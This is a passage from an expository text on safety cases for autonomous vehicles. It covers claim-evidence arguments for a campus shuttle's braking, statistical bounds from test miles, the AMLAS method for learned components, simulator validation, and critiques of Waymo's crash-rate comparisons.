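    - C7. A shuttle that brakes in this way stops within 12 m.
      - C8. A fully loaded shuttle stopped within 12 m in every track test on a wet road, at 25 km/h on the level and at 22 km/h on a slope of 1 in 12.
        - Evidence: The track test report.
      - C9 (side-claim). No permitted combination of load, speed, slope and weather needs a longer distance than the tested ones.
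        - Evidence: The calculated stopping distance for each stretch of the route.
        - Assumption: Ground staff keep the road clear of wet leaves.
    - C10 (side-claim). The shuttle can fail to stop in time only by registering the person late, by braking late or too weakly, or by needing more than 12 m.
      - Evidence: An independent engineer's review of the sequence from detection to standstill.
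  - C11 (side-claim). Such encounters happen at most once every 10 km, and at most one failure in five injures somebody.
    - Evidence: Counts from the existing minibuses, and injury records for low-speed impacts.
    - Assumption: People will walk in front of the shuttle no more often than they do in front of the minibuses.

A reader can check the arithmetic from the bottom up. C3 allows 6 failures per 100,000 encounters, C6 allows 3 and C7 allows none, so the total is at most 9, which is within the 10 that C2 allows. That upper limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together. One encounter every 10 km makes 100,000 encounters per million kilometres. C2 allows 10 failures over that distance, and if one in five injures somebody, that makes two injuries.

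Writing out C9 would expose a design mistake. The engineers limited the speed to 22 km/h only on the steepest stretch, but on a gentle slope of 1 in 40, still at 25 km/h, the shuttle needs 12.2 m to stop. This would not show up in the track tests, which cover only the level road and the steepest slope. The engineers would find it when they calculated the stopping distance for every stretch, and they would then extend the 22 km/h limit to all downhill stretches.

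The words "standing in, or walking across" come from a similar discovery. A person walking towards the shuttle at 1.4 m/s also closes the gap. If the software registered that person at 12 m on the steepest slope, the shuttle would still be moving at about 11 km/h when it hit them. The engineers could have required detection at 17 m. Instead they narrowed C1, so the case is unfinished until they write another branch for people who walk towards the shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that narrowing a claim and adding the missing part above it leaves the original argument intact.

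One step is still not deductive. Software with a miss rate worse than 6 in 100,000 could, by luck, complete all 50,000 encounters in C4 without a miss. The probability of this is just under 5%, and the case should include that figure. C6 has the same weakness and also lacks the separate claim about what the engineers measured.

Nobody can check the assumption under C11 until the shuttle runs. Students who learn that the shuttle always stops may start walking in front of it on purpose, which would increase the number of encounters.

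C3 is also weaker than C7 because it rests on tests of a learned component, while C7 rests on physics as well as tests. More recordings would not change that. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems, which their developers understand almost completely. They warn that systems using machine learning may lack the structure and design that could give reasons to believe a claim about them.

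### A weak version of the same branch

A different author could cover the same hazard like this.

- W1. The shuttle is safe for pedestrians.
  - Fault: The claim has no limit and no operating conditions, so no result could show that it is false.
  - W2. The pedestrian detector is highly accurate.
    - Evidence: It found 99.9% of the people in a standard set of photographs.
    - Fault: The test did not measure how far away the people were when the detector found them.
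  - W3. The brakes meet their specification.
    - Evidence: Stopping tests on a dry, level track.
    - Fault: The route has slopes, and the shuttle runs in rain.
  - W4. The developer followed a recognised safety standard.
    - Evidence: An auditor's certificate.
    - Fault: The audit covered the development process, which leaves the stopping distance unknown.
  - W5. A supervisor can stop the shuttle at any time.
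    - Evidence: Training records.
    - Fault: At 25 km/h the shuttle covers 12 m in 1.7 seconds, and nobody has tested whether a supervisor watching a video feed can react that fast.
  - Fault in the step up to W1: No side-claim explains why W2 to W5 are enough.

All the evidence here may be genuine, but 99.9% still means one miss in a thousand. If the shuttle failed to stop after each miss, it would injure 20 people per million kilometres, ten times the limit in C1. Readers of the weak version can't see this because it gives no limit to compare the figure with. A sixth subclaim with more good evidence would make the argument longer and probably more persuasive, but it wouldn't repair any of these faults.

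### How large real cases are

The shuttle's branch has 11 claims and covers part of one hazard. The six published arguments that Diemert and Weber (2026) examined in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* are much larger, with 261 to 503 nodes each and an average of about 370. They include arguments for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN (330 nodes), pipeline inspection (352) and a medical ventilator (285). These counts include recorded defeaters, which many cases lack. Claims and evidence alone average about 255 nodes.

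Six arguments are a small sample, but the figures suggest roughly how much work is involved. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 370 nodes would need about 62 hours, not counting time to read the test reports behind them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides an example closer to the shuttle, a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system.

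### Reusing arguments

Few developers want to write hundreds of nodes from scratch, so they start from templates and patterns. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "template" for a blueprint of a whole case and "pattern" for a reusable fragment, although many authors use the words interchangeably.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates at Adelard for autonomous systems with learned components. One covers a learned sensor that engineers cannot fully trust by itself. Simpler guards monitor the sensor, and a recovery function slows or stops the vehicle when a guard signals a problem. An environment guard checks for conditions unlike those in training, such as fog. A health guard checks for signs that the learned model is unreliable, such as a different output after a tiny change to an image. A behaviour guard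 checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. The template uses conventional software for the guards and recovery function so that engineers can verify them by established methods.

The argument has a claim for the sensor, one for the guards and one for the recovery function. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this structure is unremarkable. The difficult part is the side-claim that the three together give the system the property it needs. The sensor and a guard may fail together if they use the same camera. A guard that is too sensitive may keep stopping the vehicle in dangerous places. A behaviour guard may also miss an error that stays within normal bounds, such as a false "no pedestrian ahead".

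The report also calculates that if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote among them finds 99.1%. But if all five miss the same objects, the vote still finds only 90%. An engineer who copies the calculation without a side-claim about independence therefore has no support for the higher figure. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side-claims out of their diagrams to save space. They warn that a real case would need them, but a hurried reader could miss the warning.

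UL 4600 is less specific. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes it as prescribing the topics that a safety case must address. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard requires no particular technology or design, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, and developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle.

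Its long lists of prompts are probably the best available defence against forgetting a hazard, but they suit some machines better than others. ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) explains that the first edition has extensive prompts for light road vehicles and makes no specific attempt to provide them for anything else. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added trucks. The developer of a delivery drone would have to add more prompts of its own.

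Conformance to UL 4600 is easy to overrate. The standard's scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standards & Engagement Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. An assessment report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the case, so someone who reads only the report can learn that the developer addressed a topic such as pedestrians but cannot judge the reasoning.

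Wagner and Carlan wrote the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework at Edge Case Research, a safety company, to help developers comply with UL 4600. Its top claim is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Three main subclaims support this: the organisation has sound safety management and culture, the engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and the operator finds and fixes hazards that appear in service. The company has published the top nine levels of the argument but not its templates for evidence.

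Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that it is hard to supply useful content without over-prescribing the details. They kept the published argument general and focused on processes. A developer who adopts it gets a sensible outline but still has to work out why its vehicle will stop on the slopes where it operates.

They also show that their framework agrees with those of Uber, Aurora and Waymo. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the frameworks are not independent. A team from Edge Case Research reviewed Uber's framework, and Aurora adopted it after buying Uber's self-driving group. Koopman was Edge Case Research's chief technology officer when UL 4600 appeared.

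Newer vehicles need patterns that older templates lack. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns for cars driven by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse when somebody is behind it. One pattern is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both contain placeholders for the details of a particular system. To fill in the second, Yu and colleagues extend the usual hazard analysis to include safe events, which are the expected results of following a safe instruction.

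Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on SimLingo, a research system running in the CARLA driving simulator, using nine situations such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. None distinguishes day from night or an empty road from a crowded one, although these differences can determine whether an instruction is dangerous. The case therefore needs a side-claim that nine situations are enough. They also leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, so the patterns are a starting point and nowhere near sufficient for a car on public roads.

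Their procedure also illustrates a risk in all templates, which is that an analyst with a deadline will probably find something to enter as evidence for a claim even when nothing suitable exists. After building the claims, the analyst goes through the lowest-level ones and finds a suitable item of evidence for each in the system's documents. Yu and colleagues expect the work to reveal safety deficits, but the written procedure doesn't say what to do when no document supports a claim.

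Templates still save work, because they give a small team reasoning that specialists have already examined and let a reviewer concentrate on what is new. Bloomfield and Rushby want templates to carry their justification with them, like subroutines in a program. They contrast this with tools that treat a template as a diagram to paste in, which leaves the author to justify the pasted part again. They also want some side-claims to act as preconditions that an author must establish before applying the template.

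Suppose a second university copies the shuttle branch and changes only the name of the campus. Its road crosses a busy market, where people walk in front of vehicles once every kilometre. Every test result is still correct, but C11 is now wrong by a factor of ten, and so is the injury figure in C1. If C11 had been a precondition, the second university would have had to count its own pedestrians before using the argument.

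### Waymo's method

Waymo built its case largely from methods it was already using. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company argues that its robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk. The paper divides hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from the rest of the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

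For each category, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which are explicit tests of whether the remaining risk is low enough. In one method, Waymo tests the driving software in simulated and staged conflicts started by someone else. To meet the criterion, the software must do at least as well as NIEON, a model of a reference driver, across groups of scenarios and types of road user.

To see what each criterion leaves out, Favarò and colleagues place it on a map with five dimensions for behavioural hazards:

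- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo car started the conflict or responded to it
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall totals

The collision test covers only conflicts that others start, with the system working normally, and gives weaker information about the most severe crashes, so other methods have to cover the rest. Checking what each method covers is a good way to find gaps, as long as they lie along one of the five dimensions. Favarò and colleagues list the assumptions behind the scheme, which would be side-claims in Assurance 2.0. These include that Waymo can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards and that the chosen dimensions are enough to show completeness.

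The company judges the result with what it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. From the top down, reviewers ask whether each criterion is reasonable and whether together they support the top claim. From the bottom up, they ask how rigorously each method produced its evidence and whether the evidence covers enough situations. The company also uses audits and experience from the fleet to check whether it does what the case describes.

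Each criterion gets a claim with two subclaims: the criterion is reasonable, and there is credible evidence that the system meets it. The first subclaim is easy to forget. In the weak version of the shuttle's branch, for example, the author reports a score of 99.9% without asking whether that is good enough.

Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. The author must fill in two columns beside each argument and its evidence, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments, with the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Favarò and colleagues added these columns to combat confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the people who run the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

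Building from existing methods keeps the case close to what the company really does, but a hazard for which Waymo has no method could go unnoticed unless the map exposes it. Only Waymo employees write and review the case. The 2023 paper describes the method but doesn't include the finished arguments, so an outsider can use it to judge whether the plan is sensible, but not how safe the cars are.

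## Gathering evidence from testing, simulation and driving records

Every line of argument ends in evidence, which usually supports a narrower claim than the author would like. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) describe arguments they met in real safety cases, mostly for driverless ground vehicles. Developers commonly argue that a system conforms to a safety standard written for machines without autonomy, has been proven in use, has passed road tests, has passed simulated tests, or has been formally verified. All five kinds of argument can supply good evidence, but each needs a further premise that is easy to leave out.

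### Standards, past use and proof

Suppose an auditor certifies that the shuttle's braking electronics meet ISO 26262. The certificate is good evidence that a wiring fault or software bug is unlikely to disable the brakes. To conclude from it that the shuttle is safe, the author must also assume that the standard covers everything that can go wrong when nobody is driving. But ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so it does not cover a detector that works as designed and misses a child in a dark coat.

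A developer might argue from past use that a radar is safe for an autonomous vehicle because 200,000 cars have carried it for six years and nobody has blamed it for an accident. This assumes that the old use resembles the new one and that somebody would have recorded a failure. But in those cars a human was watching the road. When the radar missed something, the driver braked and nobody recorded the miss, so the radar could have been missing people every week. The same record is much better evidence that the radar survives heat and vibration, because a dead radar sets off a warning light and the owner takes the car to a garage.

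Formal verification gives the strongest results of the five, over the smallest area. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the assurance of a system into four claims:

1. The written requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The engineers' assumptions about the world are accurate.
3. A system built to the specification would meet the requirements, provided those assumptions hold.
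4. The finished software does what its specification lays down, on the same condition.

Engineers can try to prove claims 3 and 4 mathematically because each concerns how one document relates to another. They cannot prove claim 1, which relates a document to what people want, or claim 2, which relates one to the world. Even for claims 3 and 4, the developer must argue that the proof software is trustworthy and that the formal text means what the engineers think it means. The shuttle's engineers might prove that its planner never steers into a space marked as occupied. That proof would cover every path through the planner, which testing could not do, but avoiding collisions would still depend on the software marking every occupied space.

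### How many miles are enough

An argument from road testing needs the premise that the test miles are a fair sample of the miles to come, and that there are enough of them. The second half is a matter of arithmetic. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

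e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n.

The shuttle's claim C3 already relies on this rule. Its 50,000 recorded encounters without a miss give an upper bound of 3/50,000, or 6 misses per 100,000 encounters.

By the same rule, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 30 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the bound becomes 4.74/n and the requirement rises to 474 million miles.

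The test can also fail a car that meets the standard. A car whose true rate is one death per 200 million miles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. Its developer would more probably need about a billion miles. Such a car would typically cause five deaths over that distance, which gives an upper bound of 1.05 per 100 million miles, so it would still narrowly fail.

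Road tests before launch therefore cannot establish a claim about deaths. They can establish claims about frequent events such as hard braking or scraped bumpers, and they reveal situations that nobody had listed. A developer who uses scrapes as a stand-in for deaths also needs the premise that the two have the same causes. A car that drives cautiously could have very few scrapes and still fail to detect a motorcyclist at night.

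Even a long driving record can include few miles in important conditions. If a fleet covers 290 million miles in dry weather and 10 million in rain, all without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 1 per 100 million miles for the whole record, but 30 per 100 million miles for rain alone.

### What an update does to the record

All this assumes that one unchanging system drove the miles. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero with each new software version. If version A has covered 300 million miles and version B has covered 5 million, both without a death, the upper bound for B alone is 60 deaths per 100 million miles.

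Nobody thinks that a small correction makes a car 60 times as dangerous. The developer can keep using the old record, but only with a side-claim that version B is no worse than version A in any way that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a substitution step. In conventional software, engineers can often support it by showing that a change affects only one module. This is harder to show for a learned component, because retraining it to recognise scooters can alter how it responds to everything else. Replaying old recordings through the new version helps, but covers only recorded situations.

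Pooling the driving records of all software versions can hide a bad update. If a fleet drives 250 million miles with one injury crash per million, then 20 million miles on a new version with three per million, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.15 per million miles, although the cars now on the road have injury crashes three times as often.

### Why design assurance and operating experience need each other

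If road miles alone can't support a claim about very rare failures, it is puzzling that airliners get approved. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues, at Adelard and City University in London, developed a statistical explanation, which Rushby sets out.

Let p be the probability that the system has no relevant fault, judged from the way its developers designed and checked it. Let q be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have a fault. A demand can be a flight, a journey or an hour of operation. The chance of surviving n demands is

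p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n.

The first term is the chance that the system has no faults, and it stays the same however long the system runs. The second is the chance that a fault exists but never causes a failure, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The shuttle's door controller is conventional software. Suppose careful review justifies 90% belief that it has no fault that could trap a passenger, and that a faulty controller would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each journey. The controller's chance of completing 10,000 journeys without such a failure is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^10,000, which is almost exactly 90%. If the engineers ignored the review and assumed a fault, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

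A one in ten chance of trapping somebody is still far too high, and in practice nobody knows q. Operating experience helps with both problems, because each journey without a failure makes a fault less likely and suggests that any fault seldom causes trouble. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a prior distribution for q, meaning a starting belief about how probable each value is, and a regulator could dispute any choice. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the engineers can do without one. The worst possible distribution puts all its weight on a single value of q, so it is enough to find the most damaging value. After r demands without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is at least the minimum, over all values of q, of

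[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r].

After 1,000 journeys without a failure, the most damaging fault for the next 10,000 is one that causes a failure about once in 4,000 journeys. Such a fault could easily have caused no failures so far, but it would probably cause at least one in the next 10,000 journeys. The table gives the guaranteed minimum chance that the controller completes those 10,000 journeys without a failure.

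| Journeys so far, all without failure | 90% belief in no fault | 10% belief in no fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 48% |

If design assurance is weak, even a perfect record as long as the period ahead guarantees slightly worse than even odds of getting through that period without a failure. Strong design assurance with no operating record still leaves a one in ten chance that the system has a fault.

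Rushby uses this result to explain how aircraft certification can work. All the airliners of one type may make 100 million to a billion flights, but test pilots may make only about 1,000 before approval, too few to justify a prediction for the type's whole life. At first, though, the regulator needs confidence only in a few aircraft for perhaps six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six, and so on. When a fault appears, the industry investigates and repairs it. In Bishop's model, on plausible assumptions, these repairs make the fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

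Design assurance can also greatly reduce the testing needed. According to Rushby, the early nuclear regulators assumed that a protection system was faulty and typically asked for tests to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. If they had accepted a 0.9 probability that the system had no faults, testing to show a failure rate below one in 100 would have given the same overall probability of failure, and about 300 demands would have been enough.

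The method suits a door controller much better than a pedestrian detector. The shuttle's argument allows the detector to miss 6 people in 100,000, so its engineers accept that it can fail. That makes p, the probability that it is free of faults, zero, and the guaranteed chance of survival is then zero too. Rushby mentions a variant in which p covers systems that are either free of faults or have only a minuscule chance of failing, but someone would then have to justify "minuscule" for a component whose behaviour came from training data. Frequent updates are also a problem, because the r good journeys are evidence only about the version that made them.

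### Building the evidence for a learned component

Learned components need a different kind of design assurance, and the best-known method is AMLAS (assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems). Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021, before SACE, and the SMIRK safety case for pedestrian braking uses it. AMLAS starts by turning a safety requirement on the whole system into requirements that engineers can test on the learned component. For the shuttle, "stop before reaching a person" becomes "detect a person at 12 m or more", with a permitted miss rate and a list of the people, light and weather it covers.

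The engineers write the data requirements next, before they collect any data. Under AMLAS, the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images for the shuttle come from cameras at its own height on similar streets. A complete set includes every kind of person in every permitted condition, and in an accurate set each person is correctly marked. A balanced set has enough of the rare cases. If one in 200 people on the campus uses a wheelchair, a set of 4,000 people in the same proportions would include only 20 wheelchair users, too few for training or testing. Completeness is the requirement most likely to mislead, because engineers judge it against their own list of conditions. Before the university's engineers added low sun to their list, they would have counted a set of images without it as complete.

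The engineers then divide the data into three parts. They train the model on the first, use the second to compare versions during development, and keep the third, the verification data, away from the developers. A developer who adjusts the model after seeing a test result is partly fitting it to that test, so the same images become weaker evidence with each adjustment.

During training, the developers record which type of model they chose, which settings they used and why. These records help a reviewer understand the model and would help an investigator after a crash, but they are only weak evidence of how it behaves. Stronger evidence comes from verification, in which engineers test the finished model against each requirement using data they held back. They may also use formal methods, for example to prove that no small change in brightness would make the model miss a person it had detected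 in a particular image. Such a proof covers only that image and others like it, so it does not show that the model will detect people reliably on the street.

The last stage is deployment. A model that passed on a workstation may run more slowly in the vehicle, or receive images from a camera mounted 2° too low. The engineers test it again as part of the shuttle, check each assumption from the earlier stages, and decide what the shuttle will do when it encounters something unlike its training data. That response helps only if the software detects that the situation is unfamiliar. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman calls over-confidence in unfamiliar situations that go undetected the Achilles heel of machine learning. One of his examples is freshly poured concrete, which has caused problems for two robotaxi companies.

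Average accuracy is not enough evidence for any of these stages. Suppose the verification data show 100,000 people and the detector finds 99,900 of them, or 99.9%. If 500 of those people use wheelchairs and 60 of them are among the 100 missed, the detector misses 12% of wheelchair users. Its success with other people does not protect a wheelchair user who crosses in front of the shuttle every day.

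An average over images also hides how long the detector misses each person. If the detector examines ten images per second, 100 missed images could mean that it lost 100 people for a tenth of a second each, which is probably harmless, or ten people for a full second each, during which the shuttle travels 7 m. The second pattern is quite likely, because whatever hides a person in one image tends to hide them in the next. Engineers using AMLAS can write requirements that distinguish these cases, but AMLAS does not specify the numerical limits or which groups of people to count.

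### What a simulator has to show about itself

Simulation lets engineers run a dangerous situation thousands of times without risk to anyone. The results are evidence about the real shuttle only if the simulated one fails when the real one would. A million simulated encounters without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only inside the simulator. If the simulated wet road has too much grip, running a million more encounters won't correct the error.

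The engineers can test this premise by repeating track tests in the simulator. Suppose they compare 60 stops. In the 50 stops on a dry track, the simulated shuttle needs 0.2 m more than the real one, and in the ten wet downhill stops it needs 1 m less. The average error is zero, so a report that gave only the average would hide these errors. Underestimating the stopping distance on wet slopes is dangerous. On the slope of 1 in 40, where the real shuttle needs 12.2 m to stop, the simulator would predict 11.2 m and the shuttle would wrongly pass.

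A case that relies on simulation should therefore report the size and direction of the simulator's errors for each condition, and limit its conclusions to the range in which the simulator has been compared with reality. The comparison must also cover the quantity in the claim. A simulator that predicts stopping distance well may be useless for testing a camera, because a learned detector can recognize computer-generated people more or less reliably than real ones. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, which is reasonable in a study of braking but would have invalidated a claim about detection.

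The choice of situations matters as much as their realism. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in a driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one responding. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crashes people have, but they cannot cover crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the records contained none.

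### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless operation. Its latest update, dated 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million miles driven with no human driver in the car through the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% are not reported to the police. It does not correct for underreporting in the other two outcomes below. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in a peer-reviewed journal when Waymo's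 total stood at 56.7 million miles.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as graphs. The intervals in the table are instead calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, about 3, 183 and 80, assuming the human rates are exactly right. They account only for chance. The most serious category has only three crashes, so two more would cut the reduction from 95% to 91%. Waymo also classes a case as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time.

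The 3/n rule helps interpret the results by city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles it had none in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it had none in 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta figure is therefore no evidence that Waymo is safer.

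Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because it judges its mileage too small to show a significant difference. The Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* states that Waymo needs about a billion more miles of data to support its safety claims, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

In July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provided an outside check using a different method to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers. Driverless car companies have had to report trivial contacts that no human driver would mention. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They found that only 159 of the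 736 crashes would certainly or possibly have been reported.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement about reasonable people is subjective, but they counted every doubtful case against the driverless cars.

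Some of their more detailed results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes and has an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's own, larger record shows 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than the human rate. The first figure includes every cyclist crash that a reasonable person might have reported, with or without an injury, while the second includes only injury crashes.

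### Koopman's objections and the replies

Philip Koopman raised several objections to such comparisons in 2026. He considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will take years to learn how robotaxis affect safety at scale.

One objection to Waymo's total is that it combines miles from many software versions. Waymo replies that smaller groups would give less statistical power, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. It relies on other evidence to decide whether a new version is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before any major software update, new area or new vehicle. This is a fair defence of using the total to measure how the service has affected safety so far, but a weaker one for having no separate figure for recent months. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave a total of just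 over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next quarter. At Waymo's average rate, that distance would produce about 34 injury crashes, and a doubling to 68 would stand out clearly. Waymo therefore now drives enough to report each quarter separately, at least for injuries.

Koopman also objects that remote staff still make decisions that affect safety, whatever the companies call them, and that many incidents happen because the car failed to detect that it needed help. Waymo replies that its staff only give the car extra information in unusual situations, and that an independent audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. The crash figures are valid either way, because they cover the cars and the staff together. But if Waymo tripled its fleet without hiring more remote staff, the old record would describe a different system, so a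 safety case that uses it also needs claims about staffing and response times. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because the federal crash reports do not distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

A third concern is that many of the cars are empty, with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data for the third quarter of 2026 that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty cars do lower the injury count, but not by enough to explain the reduction in injuries. In the insurance institute's study, 81% of the crashes with empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those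 with occupied ones. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as crashes with occupied cars did, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74%.

Empty miles matter more when measuring injuries per trip. If half of all miles are driven empty, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate instead of 82%. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know how a robotaxi trip compares with an equivalent one by a human driver.

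The human baseline is also open to dispute. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, though it does compare its software with a model of such a driver before release. It also cites a study of insurance claims that it took part in and the insurer Swiss Re led. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars, and 92% fewer than human drivers in general. Another complaint is that driving during the pandemic was unusually dangerous and makes a poor standard, but Teoh and colleagues found that leaving out 2021 did not change their conclusions.

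The human baseline depends heavily on method. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, in the insurance institute's study, use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Over all cities the human rates are 3.77 and 1.49, yet the two analyses find similar reductions, 82% and 81%, because Waymo also counts minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues left out. Agreement between such different methods makes it unlikely that the choice of baseline produced the whole effect. But comparing the human rate from one study with the Waymo rate from the other would give a misleading result.

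In one such dispute, a report on New York used the city's for-hire fleet as its baseline and found that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the cars they replaced. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the finding. Waymo says that public data on crashes and mileage for taxis and ride-hailing are not good enough for such a comparison.

Koopman's concern about risk passed on to others is harder to answer with these data. A robotaxi that stops without warning may cause somebody else to crash. Waymo points out that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. Its smallest gains are in rear-end injury crashes, which are down by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections, and make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. If a Waymo car brakes and the two cars behind it collide without touching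 it, the comparison leaves that crash out.

The last objection is that a good record in a few places does not transfer to others. Teoh and colleagues agree that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's current cities get little or no snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure came from only two crashes. Waymo answers that good results in existing cities build confidence in the process it uses to approve new ones. Those results reasonably support the process, but the case for a snowy city would still need evidence about driving in snow.

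Fleet growth raises a similar problem even on familiar streets. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of quirks into problems. A situation that arises once in 50 million miles would come up about once a quarter in Waymo's present fleet, but almost every week in a fleet ten times larger. The developer may have dismissed that situation in the safety case as too rare to matter.

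## Faults found in real safety arguments

Accurate evidence cannot support a claim if the reasoning between them is faulty. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three published safety cases to find out how common such fallacies are in industry. None of the three concerned an autonomous system. Two were about European air traffic. One covered a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary study of a single safety case for the whole airspace. The third was a case for burying radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, on the grounds that the rock would stay stable enough for at least ten million years.

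### What the two reviewers found

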